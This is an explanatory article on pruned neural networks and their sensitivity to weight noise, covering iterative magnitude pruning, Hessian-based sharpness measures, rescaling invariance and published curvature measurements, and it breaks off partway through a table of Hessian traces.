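# How sensitive extremely sparse neural networks are to small changes in their weights

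## Extremely sparse networks and why people try to read them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit takes the outputs of units in the layer below, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. Training starts with random weights and changes them in many small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. A small image classifier may have a few hundred thousand weights, and a language model may have billions.

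Trained networks usually have far more weights than their task needs. Pruning permanently sets some of these weights to zero, usually those judged least important. A weight of zero contributes nothing to the sum, so this effectively removes the connection. The most common measure of importance is a weight's absolute value, on the assumption that a weight near zero has little effect. A more computationally demanding measure uses second derivatives to estimate how much the loss would rise if the weight were removed. Sparsity is the share of weights that are zero, so at 95% sparsity one weight in twenty remains. The remaining weights are called surviving weights, and a network that uses all the weights its architecture allows is called dense.

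The mask records which weights remain after pruning. *Sparse Double Descent* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2022) writes it as a list $m$ of ones and zeros, one entry for each of the network's $d$ weights. The pruned network uses $m_i w_i$ in place of each weight $w_i$, and its sparsity is $1 - \sum_i m_i / d$, the share of weights removed. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) instead uses "sparsity" for the share that remains, so its 3.6% is 96.4% in the usual sense.

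Pruning reduces a network's capacity, measured here as its number of nonzero weights. *SAFE* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) states the task as a constrained minimisation: find the weights with the lowest loss, subject to at most $k$ of them being nonzero. Solving this exactly would mean trying every possible set of zeros, and even a toy network of 100 weights has about 17 trillion ways of keeping ten. Every practical method is therefore approximate. When people call a pruned network "minimal", they mean that a particular method could not make it smaller, though a smaller network that does the same job may well exist.

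### How people make them

The way to make a network sparse that takes the least computation is to prune it once, after training, by scoring the weights and deleting all those below a cutoff. This often works at moderate sparsity but can fail badly at high sparsity. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows this for LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights. It reports perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). The dense model has a perplexity of 5.47. Pruning it with SparseGPT, a standard single-pass method, raises this to 26 at 70% sparsity, 1,514 at 90% and 5,619 at 95%, where the model is useless.

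But much of the damage is reversible. When Jang and colleagues kept training the surviving weights with the mask fixed, perplexity at 95% sparsity fell from 5,619 to 18.75. They did better still by pruning gradually and training between cuts. Their schedule removes weights quickly at first and slows down near the target, so a network headed for 95% sparsity reaches 83% halfway through the pruning period. This gave a perplexity of 13.48 at 95% sparsity and 19.67 at 99%. These scores are still poor compared with the dense model's 5.47, so the paper's phrase "retains strong performance" needs some care. The comparison does show that a sparse network's quality depends heavily on whether the surviving weights are trained to compensate for the ones removed.

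A network can also be made sparse from the start, without ever training the dense version. The mask may then stay fixed, or it may change during training as weak connections are removed and new ones are added elsewhere. Li, Durrant and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Sparsity*, compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. At 99% sparsity, a mid-sized image network reached 82% accuracy with a fixed mask and about 93% with either of two methods that change the mask. It is apparently hard to tell before training which connections a network should keep.

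### Iterative magnitude pruning

Much of the research on extreme sparsity relies on one gradual method, iterative magnitude pruning (IMP). Frankle and Carbin's version works as follows.

1. Give a dense network random weights and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Set the smallest surviving weights to zero, typically 20% of them, and record this in the mask.
4. Reset the other surviving weights to the values in the copy.
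5. Train again with the mask in force, then return to step 3.

Each pruning round keeps four fifths of the remaining weights, so $n$ rounds leave $0.8^n$ of the original weights. Passing 95% sparsity takes 14 rounds and passing 99% takes 21, with a full training run in each round. Needing this much training is one reason why most of this work uses small networks.

Step 4 throws away everything the surviving weights have learned. Frankle and Carbin included it because they wanted to know whether a sparse network could have learned the task on its own. Their simplest case was LeNet-300-100, a handwritten-digit classifier with 266,000 weights. With 21% of its weights left, it reached its best validation loss 38% sooner than the dense network did. Accuracy on fresh examples rose slightly under moderate pruning and returned to the dense network's level only when 3.6% of the weights, somewhat under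 10,000, remained. These results depended heavily on the starting values. When Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but drew new random weights, accuracy fell below the original network's with about 21% of the weights left, whereas with the old starting values it held until 2.9%.

This led them to propose the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a dense network with random weights contains a much smaller subnetwork, called a winning ticket, that can be trained alone from the same initial values and match the whole network's accuracy in no more training time. The original method was unreliable on deeper networks, so researchers began resetting the remaining weights to their values from a few hundred or a few thousand steps into the first training run. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) found in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* that with a reset to step 500 or later, a 20-layer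 image network could match its dense original with 16.8% of the weights.

How independent a winning ticket is of the dense network it came from remains uncertain. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, found that even large networks can be rewound to their initial weights if the training method is stable enough. They also found evidence that the tickets retrain into the same region of solutions as the dense network, and concluded that nobody could have found the existing tickets without training the dense network first. If they are right, a network produced by IMP is more a reduced version of the dense network's solution than a new solution. That would make it more useful for learning about the dense network.

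### What counts as extreme

As a network is pruned, its accuracy typically stays fairly level over a wide range of sparsity and then drops steeply. "Extreme" best describes the sparsity just before the drop, where the network still does its task but can't lose many more weights without failing. No single percentage marks where this range begins. He et al. call the range beyond it the collapsed phase, in which accuracy falls even on the training examples.

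The sparsity at which accuracy collapses varies widely. *Breaking the Compression Barrier* (Liu, Praveen and Sheng, 2026) reports that VGG16, an image network, collapsed at about 98% sparsity when weights were removed individually and at about 90% when whole channels were removed. A vision transformer, a more recent design, collapsed at about 60% when larger structures were removed. In both networks, most of the structure changed little as accuracy collapsed, while a few components suffered nearly all the damage. One known cause of sudden failure is layer-collapse, described in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020), in which the pruning method removes every weight in one layer while prunable weights remain elsewhere, so no signal can get through.

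Liu and colleagues see a cliff with both one-shot and iterative pruning, and infer that the limit is intrinsic to the network. This seems too strong, because the cliff could appear with both methods but at different sparsities, and there is good evidence that its position changes. Researchers long treated 50–70% sparsity as a practical ceiling for language models, but Jang and colleagues went well past it by pruning gradually and retraining. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a strong existing method fell to 10% accuracy at 99.99% sparsity, no better than guessing. Their own method reached 70.6% with the same number of distinct weights, partly by using some of them in several places. So how close a network is to collapse at a given sparsity depends on the task, the architecture and how the network was pruned.

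Pruning can remove nearly all the weights from a network trained on an easy task such as digit recognition. The usual test bed is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, and a common network for it is LeNet-5, which has 431,080 weights in one widely used version. In 2015, *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* reported a twelvefold reduction by pruning, which would leave about 36,000. *Regularization-based Pruning of Irrelevant Weights in Deep Neural Architectures* (2022) went much further. Its method adds a penalty during training that pushes irrelevant weights towards zero, removes them, and then trains for five more passes through the data without the penalty. This left fewer than 1,500 nonzero weights, about one in 290, which is few enough to list on a few sheets of paper. Accuracy stayed close to the best of the competing methods.

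This result may not generalise. *Training Behavior of Sparse Neural Network Topologies* (2018), which also reached 99% sparsity on MNIST with less than one percent loss of accuracy, attributes this to LeNet-5 being oversized for the problem. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020) puts its MNIST experiments in an appendix because such results often fail to carry over to larger settings. A sparsity of over 99% therefore partly reflects how oversized the original network was. This may not matter to someone trying to read the pruned network, who has the same 1,500 weights to understand whatever the size of the original.

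### The hope of reading what is left

Engineers prune networks to save memory and computing time, but the wish to understand networks is nearly as old a motive. Mozer and Smolensky (1988) proposed trimming the least relevant units from a trained network partly in order to describe its behaviour "in terms of minimal 'rules.'" Setiono (1997) turned the idea into a procedure in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*. After pruning a network, he wrote rules for the possible values of each internal unit that had few remaining inputs. If a unit still had too many, he split its job into a new small network, which he trained and pruned, repeating this until every unit had few inputs. On problems from molecular biology and signal processing, he obtained fairly compact sets of rules that predicted well.

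A unit with fewer inputs is easier to understand because a much smaller table can describe its behaviour completely. A first-layer unit in the dense LeNet-300-100 takes all 784 pixels of an image as input. If each pixel were either black or white, the unit's table would need $2^{784}$ rows, a number with 237 digits. At 99% sparsity, if pruning is even across units, the same unit has about eight inputs and its table has 256 rows. A person can go through 256 rows, and will probably notice a pattern long before the end, such as "on when the centre is dark and the left edge is not". Each first-layer weight in a fully connected network also belongs to one pixel, so the surviving connections can be drawn on the image. With luck, describing every unit this way, layer by layer, produces a written account of the whole computation that somebody could check by hand.

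Researchers now have the same hope for language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models with as few as one in a thousand weights nonzero and traced a task to nine connections. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) found short, reliable descriptions for 10–15% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% or less in two dense models.

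In a dense network, several weights or units do the same work, so losing one has little effect. Pruning removes this redundancy. In a network pruned until it barely works, each remaining weight may need a precise value, so that a small change to any of them, such as one caused by rounding or a memory fault, ruins the output. Suppose someone reads such a network of 1,500 weights and concludes that a certain unit detects a closed loop. That description may be true and still omit the exact balance among the weights that makes the network work. This balance may also be an accident of one pruning run, in which case it would be a poor guide to how the dense network does the task, let alone to how the task has to be done.

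The worry combines two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether extremely sparse networks tolerate changes to their weights less well than dense ones do. The second is whether, if they do, this should concern someone who wants to read the network and has no plans to run it on faulty hardware.

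## What it means for a network to be sensitive to small weight changes

Whether sparse networks are more sensitive to weight changes than dense ones depends on how large the change to each weight is, whether the changes are random or chosen to do the most harm, and whether pruned weights can also change from zero. Changing just one of these conditions can reverse which of two networks is more sensitive.

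### From curvature to expected damage

Put a network's $d$ weights in a list $w$, write $L(w)$ for its loss, and add a small change $\epsilon_i$ to each weight $w_i$. A Taylor expansion, the standard way to approximate a smooth function near a point, gives the new loss:

$$L(w+\epsilon) \approx L(w) + \sum_i g_i\,\epsilon_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i\sum_j H_{ij}\,\epsilon_i\,\epsilon_j$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope of the loss along weight $i$, and $H_{ij}$ is the second derivative with respect to weights $i$ and $j$. The matrix of these second derivatives is the Hessian. A diagonal entry $H_{ii}$ is the curvature along weight $i$, or how fast the loss bends upwards when only that weight moves. The other entries measure how moving one weight changes the effect of moving another. At a minimum of the loss, every slope is zero and only the curvature term remains. A minimum is sharp if the loss rises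 quickly around it and flat if the loss rises slowly.

Now suppose the changes are random and independent, with mean zero and the same variance $s^2$ for every weight. This is absolute noise. The slope term averages to zero because upward and downward changes cancel. The products $\epsilon_i\epsilon_j$ of two different changes also average to zero, because the changes are independent. Only the squares remain, and each has an average of $s^2$:

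$$\text{expected rise in loss} \approx \frac{s^2}{2}\sum_i H_{ii}$$

The diagonal entries sum to the trace of the Hessian, so this one number predicts the average increase in loss. Because the slope term drops out, the estimate also holds for a network that stopped training slightly short of a minimum, as most do.

Relative noise is proportional to each weight's own size. If every weight changes by a random fraction of itself, and these fractions have variance $r^2$, then the change to weight $i$ has variance $r^2w_i^2$. The same steps give:

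$$\text{expected rise in loss} \approx \frac{r^2}{2}\sum_i w_i^2\,H_{ii}$$

In *Understanding the effect of sparsity on neural networks robustness*, Timpl, Entezari and colleagues (2021) use noise of this kind and measure sensitivity by the average change in loss. They suggest that the noise could also represent rounding error.

Both formulas hold only for small changes. A hardware fault that turns a weight of 0.1 into 1,000 takes the network far outside the region that the Hessian describes. One can also measure the average damage without second derivatives by adding noise to the weights many times, averaging the rise in loss and dividing by the noise variance. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) computes sharpness both ways and shows that the two results agree, up to a constant factor, as the noise shrinks towards zero.

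### One hundred weights or one

Sensitivity depends heavily on the kind of noise, as a toy example shows. A unit in a dense network receives the same signal through 100 parallel connections, each with a weight of 0.01, and adds up the results. When the signal is 1, the output is 1. Pruning removes 99 of the connections and retraining raises the remaining weight to 1, so the output is still 1. The loss is half the squared error of the output.

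Suppose we add absolute noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight. The pruned unit's output is then typically off by 0.01. In the dense unit, 100 independent errors partly cancel, so the typical size of their sum grows only with the square root of their number. The dense unit's output is typically off by $\sqrt{100}\times 0.01 = 0.1$, ten times the pruned unit's error.

With relative noise of 10%, the pruned unit's single weight is off by 0.1, and so is its output. Each weight in the dense unit is off by only 0.001, so its output is off by $\sqrt{100}\times 0.001 = 0.01$, and the pruned unit's error is now ten times larger.

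The signal is 1, so every second derivative of this loss equals 1, which makes the formulas easy to check. Their predictions match half the square of each typical output error.

| | Dense: 100 weights of 0.01 | Pruned: one weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of $H_{ii}$ (trace) | 100 | 1 |
| Sum of $w_i^2H_{ii}$ | 0.01 | 1 |
| Output error, absolute noise of 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Output error, relative noise of 10% | 0.01 | 0.1 |
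| Expected rise in loss, absolute noise | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| Expected rise in loss, relative noise | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

Having many weights therefore helps against relative noise, because each error is tiny and the errors partly cancel, but it hurts against absolute noise, because each extra weight adds another error of fixed size. The benefit depends on the errors being independent. If all the weights drifted upwards by 10% together, both outputs would be off by 0.1.

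The reversal happens because the surviving weight grew. With a signal of 1, the output error under relative noise depends on the sum of the squared weights. If the weights must add up to 1 and none is negative, that sum is smallest when they are all equal and largest when one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. If pruning deleted some weights without changing the others, it would reduce the output error under both kinds of noise, but it would also change the output itself. Real layers are presumably somewhere in between, because their surviving weights grow a little and their positive and negative weights partly cancel. The example proves that the ranking can reverse, but finding out how often it does requires experiments.

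The appropriate kind of noise depends on where the errors come from. A memory device that disturbs every stored value by about the same amount produces absolute noise. Copying out the weights to two significant figures produces errors roughly proportional to each weight, which is closer to what happens when a person describes a network. Rounding by a computer can resemble either, depending on how the allowed values are spaced.

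### The average case and the worst case

The trace describes the average effect of random noise. A worst-case measure instead uses the most harmful change of a given total length $\rho$, defined as the square root of $\sum_i \epsilon_i^2$. At a minimum of the loss, the greatest possible rise in loss is about $\frac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\rho^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. This eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction, which may involve changing many weights at once. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) derives this form for a common worst-case measure that divides the rise by one plus the loss.

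A random change of the same length spreads over all $d$ directions and raises the loss on average by $\frac{1}{2}\rho^2$ times the mean eigenvalue (the trace divided by $d$). The ratio of the worst-case increase to the average increase is therefore the largest eigenvalue divided by the mean. The dense unit with 100 weights has one eigenvalue of 100, for moving all its weights up or down together, and 99 eigenvalues of zero. The mean is 1, so the worst change raises the loss 100 times as much as a random one does on average. The pruned unit has only one weight, so its worst-case and average increases are equal.

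Random noise almost never lines up with the steepest direction, so the trace is the better guide to its effect. The largest eigenvalue matters if someone chooses the changes to do harm, or if a common cause pushes many weights the same way. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) notes that earlier work mostly found worst-case sharpness to be the better predictor of generalization, meaning how well a network does on new examples. That isn't a reason to prefer it here, because a measure could predict accuracy on new images very well and still overstate the harm from random faults by a factor of a hundred.

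The worst-case formula also helps explain why magnitude pruning works. Deleting weights moves the network through weight space by a distance equal to the square root of the sum of the squared deleted weights. In *Analyzing Lottery Ticket Hypothesis from PAC-Bayesian Theory Perspective*, Sakamoto and Sato (2022) use this to bound the effect of pruning by half the squared distance times the largest eigenvalue along the path from the original weights to the pruned ones. Removing the smallest weights keeps the distance small. The argument assumes that the largest eigenvalue is about the same whichever weights are removed, and Sakamoto and Sato offer it only as a brief insight.

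### Sharper per weight

Pruning can raise a network's average curvature per weight without making the network more sensitive to noise. For example, if 100 of a network's 1,000 weights have a curvature of 1 and the other 900 have no effect on the loss, the trace is 100 and the average curvature per weight is 0.1. Pruning the 900 idle weights leaves the trace at 100 but raises the average to 1, so by that measure the network becomes ten times sharper. Yet absolute noise of variance $s^2$ on every weight raises the loss by $50s^2$ both before and after pruning, and the damage from relative noise is also unchanged.

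The average per weight does matter in some situations. If an experimenter fixes the total length of the random change instead of the noise on each weight, about nine tenths of the squared length in the larger network falls on idle weights, where it has no effect, so the pruned network suffers ten times the damage. Similarly, if exactly five hardware faults occur in the larger network, most will probably hit its 900 idle weights. But if every stored weight has the same small chance of failing, the idle weights offer no protection, because the 100 that matter fail just as often with or without them. Researchers who claim that pruned networks are sharper therefore need to say what they held fixed.

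### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues raised a more general difficulty with sharpness. Many networks use the function that replaces negative sums with zero, called ReLU. If the input to a ReLU grows by a positive factor $\alpha$, so does its output. One can therefore multiply all the weights in one layer by $\alpha$, divide all the weights in the next layer by $\alpha$, and get a network that gives exactly the same output for every input. (If the units also have constant offsets, these need matching adjustments.)

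Rescaling does change the curvature. Stretching a layer's weights by $\alpha$ divides the second derivatives within that layer by $\alpha^2$, and shrinking the next layer by the same factor multiplies its second derivatives by $\alpha^2$. Suppose two layers each contribute 50 to a Hessian trace of 100. With $\alpha = 10$, their contributions become 0.5 and 5,000, so the trace is about fifty times larger although the function is the same. Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling can make any minimum with a nonzero Hessian arbitrarily sharp. In deeper networks it can increase many eigenvalues at once, so ignoring a few steep directions doesn't solve the problem. Measuring the volume of the connected region where the loss stays low doesn't work either. Every minimum of such a network has infinite volume, because its rescaled copies form an endless chain with equal loss.

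They were arguing against the claim that flat minima generalize better. Two networks that compute the same function generalize equally well, so a measure that differs between them can't by itself explain generalization. The objection is weaker when sharpness is used to measure fragility. The rescaled network is more fragile under absolute noise, since an error of 0.01 does more harm in a layer whose weights are a tenth of their former size. Sharpness describes the particular set of weights that an engineer has to run.

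The objection is serious for anyone who wants to interpret the network. Rescaling leaves every unit responding to the same things, so a verbal description of one version fits the other equally well. If absolute sharpness can differ fiftyfold between the two versions, it can't be used to judge whether the description is good. Any argument that a network is uninterpretable because it is fragile has to use a measure of fragility that rescaling doesn't change.

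Differences in scale also arise in ordinary training. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10 twice, using 128 images per training step and then 8,192, and plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions. The small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one sharp. When they repeated the experiment with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, the ranking flipped, though the small-batch network generalized better in both cases. The ranking flipped because small batches mean more training steps, so weight decay shrank the small-batch network's weights more. The size of the weights did not affect what the network computed, because it used batch normalization, which rescales each unit's output to a standard size. Pruned and dense networks often have different training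 histories too, so a comparison of their raw Hessians could be misleading for the same reason.

### Cancelling the scale

Relative noise avoids the problem. When a layer's weights grow by a factor of $\alpha$, each $w_i^2$ grows by $\alpha^2$ and each $H_{ii}$ shrinks by the same factor, so their product doesn't change. In *ASAM*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) define the worst-case counterpart, called adaptive sharpness. It is the largest rise in loss over all weight changes whose total size stays within a limit, where each change is first divided by the size of its weight.

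Kwon and colleagues give an example in which the product of two weights determines the loss. If the weights are (1, 1), lowering the second by 1/3 reduces the product from 1 to 2/3. If they are (3, 1/3), the same step reduces the product from 1 to zero. Shrinking the second weight by a third of its own size instead reduces the product to 2/3 in both cases. They prove in general that rescaling the weights doesn't change adaptive sharpness if it leaves the loss unchanged. They also compared ordinary and adaptive sharpness with the generalization gap, the difference between a network's loss on fresh examples and on its training examples. In one version of the comparison, the rank correlation was 0.174 for ordinary sharpness and 0.636 for adaptive sharpness, though the adaptive measure did worse when the networks differed only in dropout rate, a training setting.

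Other measures correct for the scale of whole layers. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies a Hessian-based measure by the squared length of the weights, and *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) defines a trace-based measure for a chosen layer that is also unaffected by rescaling. However, Kwon and colleagues point out that normalizing by layer, which uses only a layer's overall size, doesn't cancel the rescaling of a single unit's incoming and outgoing weights.

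The usual tool for drawing pictures of the loss is filter normalization, which Li and colleagues introduced. A filter here means the group of weights that produces one unit's output, or one channel's output in an image network. The method draws a random direction $d$ in weight space and then stretches or shrinks its part for each filter $j$ in layer $i$ until it is as long as the filter itself:

$$d_{i,j} \leftarrow \frac{d_{i,j}}{\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}\,\lVert \theta_{i,j}\rVert$$

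Here $\theta_{i,j}$ holds the filter's weights and the double bars mean length. The curvature of the loss along this direction is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so the plot shows average-case sensitivity. When Li and colleagues redrew their batch-size comparison this way, the large-batch solutions were slightly sharper both with and without weight decay, which is consistent with their worse test results.

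Filter normalization sits between absolute and relative noise. Every weight in a filter gets noise of the same typical size, which scales with the filter's overall magnitude. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) uses this instead of scaling the noise by each weight, citing issues with the latter. One likely issue is that a weight near zero would receive almost no noise, however steep the loss is along it. The paper's conclusions mostly held without filter normalization too.

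*Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) found that filter normalization doesn't prevent the plotted values from exploding for some networks, and concluded that the field still needs a better normalization. Bain (2021), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Winning Lottery Tickets*, trained a small network on images of clothing with batch sizes from 2 to 16,000. As the batch size grew, the filter-normalized surfaces went from flat to sharp and back to flat. Accuracy was highest at batch sizes between 160 and 1,600, so flatness didn't track generalization. This is evidence against using the plots to predict accuracy on new examples. To study fragility, however, the plots only need to cancel differences in scale, and Bain's result doesn't show that they fail to do so.

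### Three neighbourhoods of a pruned network

Every measure described so far compares a network with its neighbours in weight space. The neighbours of a dense network are obvious, but a pruned network also has thousands or millions of positions where a weight used to be. Sakamoto and Sato list three ways to handle these positions.

One way to measure sensitivity is to add noise only to the surviving weights and keep every pruned weight at zero. This treats the mask as a fixed part of the network. It matches training, which could change only the surviving weights, and it suits anyone who stores or describes only the nonzero weights.

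Noise can be added at every position, including the zeros. The dense and pruned networks then have the same number of dimensions, which looks like a fairer comparison, and the approach suits hardware that stores zeros in the same way as other values. But training never adjusted the pruned positions, so the network may not be at a minimum with respect to them, and moving some of them away from zero might lower the loss. Sakamoto and Sato doubt whether flatness has any meaning at such a point. Their doubt seems too strong for average-case measures, because the effects of the slopes still cancel on average under random noise, and the expected change in loss is well defined, although it can be negative.

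The **re-dense** test restores the pruned weights, trains the whole network again until it settles, and measures the flatness there. He et al. devised it because they thought comparing flatness between spaces of different dimension might be unfair. They started the restored weights at zero and trained everything at a low learning rate for as long as the sparse network had trained. They reasoned that if the sparse solution lay in a wide, flat basin, small steps would keep the network in it.

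After He and colleagues restored the pruned weights and resumed training, highly sparse networks moved away from the sparse solution. The loss fell steadily along the straight line from the sparse solution to the re-dense one, which suggests that the sparse solution was not a minimum in the larger weight space. This makes the re-dense measurement hard to interpret, because it describes where the network ended up rather than the sparse solution. The researchers had also deliberately mislabelled some of the training examples, and the restored weights let the network memorise them. On clean data, moving away would have reduced the loss less.

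The unit with one surviving weight of 1 shows how much the three can differ. Absolute noise of 0.01 on the survivor alone gives an output error of 0.01. With noise on the 99 empty positions as well, the error is 0.1, as in the dense unit. In the re-dense test, the restored unit already has the correct output, so plain training doesn't change its weights and the error is again 0.1. Weight decay, however, would slowly move the weights towards the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which is very nearly 100 weights of 0.01, so the experimenter would end up measuring the dense unit instead of the pruned one.

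Sakamoto and Sato argue for the survivors-only definition on theoretical grounds. PAC-Bayesian theory bounds a network's error on new examples using the average loss of randomly perturbed copies of the network and a penalty for how far those copies lie from a distribution chosen in advance. Sakamoto and Sato compared two versions of this bound on 90%-sparse image networks that IMP had produced at various learning rates. One version added noise only to the surviving weights and penalized distance from the initial weights. It separated the winning tickets from the networks trained at too high a learning rate. The other version added noise at every position and penalized distance from zero, which made the failed networks look better than they were.

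The two versions differ in two respects, though, and Sakamoto and Sato trace the failure to the penalty. In the failed networks, many weights had moved close to zero, which makes the distance from zero small. The experiment therefore supports measuring distance from the initial weights, but it leaves open how much the choice of noisy positions contributed. The better, practical reason for the survivors-only definition is that a written account of a pruned network has no entry for a removed connection, so errors in it can only concern the surviving weights.

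Under relative noise, the survivors-only and all-positions definitions are equivalent, because a weight of zero receives no noise. Under filter normalization, they can give different results. For example, suppose a unit has ten incoming weights of size 1 and 90 so tiny that they make no difference. The filter's length is about 3.2, and a random direction of that length, spread over 100 weights, moves each by about 0.32. If the 90 tiny weights are pruned and the direction covers only the survivors, it moves each of them by about 1, and the loss rises ten times as much even though the unit is effectively the same. If the direction also covers the empty positions, each surviving weight still moves by about 0.32, and the loss rises as much as it did before pruning. Bain drew filter-normalized plots of networks with as little as 3% of their weights left but does not say which kind of direction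 he used.

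## Whether heavily pruned networks sit in sharp minima

Several groups have measured the curvature around pruned networks, but most compared one sparse network with another. These comparisons can show what makes sparse networks sharper or flatter, but not whether they are sharper than dense ones. The few studies that measured a dense network in the same way suggest that pruning raises the curvature in the steepest directions, but they don't show that it raises the trace, which predicts the damage from random noise.

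### Comparisons with a dense network

In *Understanding the Effects of Data Parallelism and Sparsity on Neural Network Training*, Lee, Torr and colleagues (2020) investigated why sparse networks are harder to train. They pruned image networks before training, keeping the connections that most affected the loss at the starting weights, and then trained the remaining connections. They tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) and other settings separately for every sparsity and batch size, so the sparse networks weren't trained with settings chosen for dense ones. At 90% sparsity, training still took about two to four times as many steps as for dense networks to reach the same error.

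They explain this by the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\lVert \nabla f(w) - \nabla f(w') \rVert \le L\,\lVert w - w'\rVert$$

holds for any two sets of weights $w$ and $w'$. Here $f$ is the loss and $\nabla f$ is the list of its slopes. A large $L$ means that the slopes can change quickly as the weights move. Near a given point, $L$ is about the size of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, so this is a worst-case measure of sharpness. Lee and colleagues measured it locally throughout training and averaged the results:

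| Sparsity | 0% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 1.76 |
| ResNet-8 | 3.87 | 8.74 | 9.54 | 11.18 |

Both networks end up about three times as sharp as their dense versions. Most of the increase comes after 70% sparsity in the small network, but before 50% in ResNet-8, which few people would call extreme pruning.

In theory, training takes roughly $c_1/B + c_2$ steps, where $B$ is the batch size and $c_1$ is proportional to $L$. With small batches the first term dominates, so tripling $L$ should triple the number of steps, which is within the observed range. The match is only rough, because pruning may also change the other factors in $c_1$. The figures are averages over training, so they describe the path to the minimum as much as the minimum itself.

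McDermott and Parhi (2025), in *Finding Stable Subnetworks at Initialization with Dataset Distillation*, compared a dense network with ones pruned by IMP. They calculated the diagonal of the Hessian, which is the curvature along each weight, for ConvNet-3, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. They also tested masks found with distilled data, a small set of synthetic images used in place of the real training images.

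| Network | Sparsity | Lowest and highest entry | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0% | −1.847 and 1.344 | 0.0048 | 0.0350 |
| IMP | 60% | −3.073 and 4.510 | 0.0051 | 0.0559 |
| IMP | 90% | −6.323 and 6.127 | 0.0035 | 0.0594 |
| Distilled data | 60% | −0.982 and 2.093 | 0.0047 | 0.0286 |
| Distilled data | 90% | −2.338 and 1.730 | 0.0037 | 0.0354 |

At 90% sparsity, the standard deviation of the IMP network's weights is 1.7 times that of the dense network's, and their mean is about a quarter lower. Their range is about four times as wide, but it depends on only two of the many thousands of weights.

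McDermott and Parhi don't state whether the mean includes the pruned positions. The dense network, with $N$ weights, has a trace of $0.0048N$. If the pruned network's mean covers only the surviving weights, its trace is $0.0035 \times 0.1N = 0.00035N$, about a fourteenth of the dense value. If the mean covers every position, the trace is $0.0035N$, which is 27% below the dense value.

The second case has two readings of its own. Many programs multiply each weight by its mask entry, so changing a pruned weight has no effect and the curvature there is exactly zero. If McDermott and Parhi included these zeros in their average, all the curvature belongs to the surviving tenth of the weights, whose mean is then 0.035, about seven times the dense mean. If they left the zeros out, the surviving weights are a little flatter on average than the dense network's. On every reading the trace is lower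 than the dense network's, so small absolute noise should do less damage on average to the 90%-sparse network. This is compatible with the claim by Timpl and colleagues, who tested networks with weight noise, that sparse networks are flatter.

Worst-case sharpness is probably higher in the 90%-sparse IMP network than in the dense one. The largest eigenvalue of a Hessian is never smaller than its largest diagonal entry, so it is at least 6.1 in the sparse network and at least 1.3 in the dense one. These are only lower limits, but they are consistent with the threefold rise in $L$. They should be read with some caution because some diagonal entries are negative, which is impossible at a true minimum. Either the networks were not at a minimum of the loss on the images used for the measurement, or the estimates are noisy.

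### Restoring the pruned weights

He et al. avoided the problem of counting positions by measuring sharpness after their re-dense test, when the once-pruned network had as many weights as the dense one. Highly sparse networks ended the test in sharper minima than the dense original, and the sparser the network had been before they restored its weights, the sharper the minimum. This contradicts earlier researchers' conjecture that pruning steers training towards flat minima.

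This is evidence against the conjecture, but only weak evidence that sparse solutions are themselves sharp. The networks memorised false labels after leaving the sparse solution, and those labels partly determined where they ended. The sharpness plots are for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels scrambled and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, with 40% scrambled. With clean labels, the restored networks might have ended in a flatter region.

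The dense original had memorised false labels too, so the labels alone may not explain why the restored network was sharper. The learning rate may also have contributed, since low rates generally lead to sharper minima. The dense network's rate fell from 0.1 to 0.001 during training, whereas the restored network learned the false labels at 0.001 throughout. To separate the effect of past sparsity from that of the training schedule, the experiment would need a dense network that learned the false labels at the same low rate. He and colleagues show sharpness only as plots of the loss along a filter-normalized direction, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

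### From 90% to 95% sparsity

Sakamoto and Sato give the most useful numbers on how sharpness changes at high sparsity. They measured the Hessian trace of the image networks ResNet20 and the much larger VGG16 after pruning them with IMP. SGD is the ordinary training method, while SAM and NVRM are designed to find flat minima. Each figure is an average over three pruned networks.

| Network and data | Sparsity | SGD | SAM | NVRM |
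|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 1,556 | 365 | 1,238 |
| | 95% | 1,786 | 791 | 1,218 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 90% | 4,010 | 2,071 | 3,190 |
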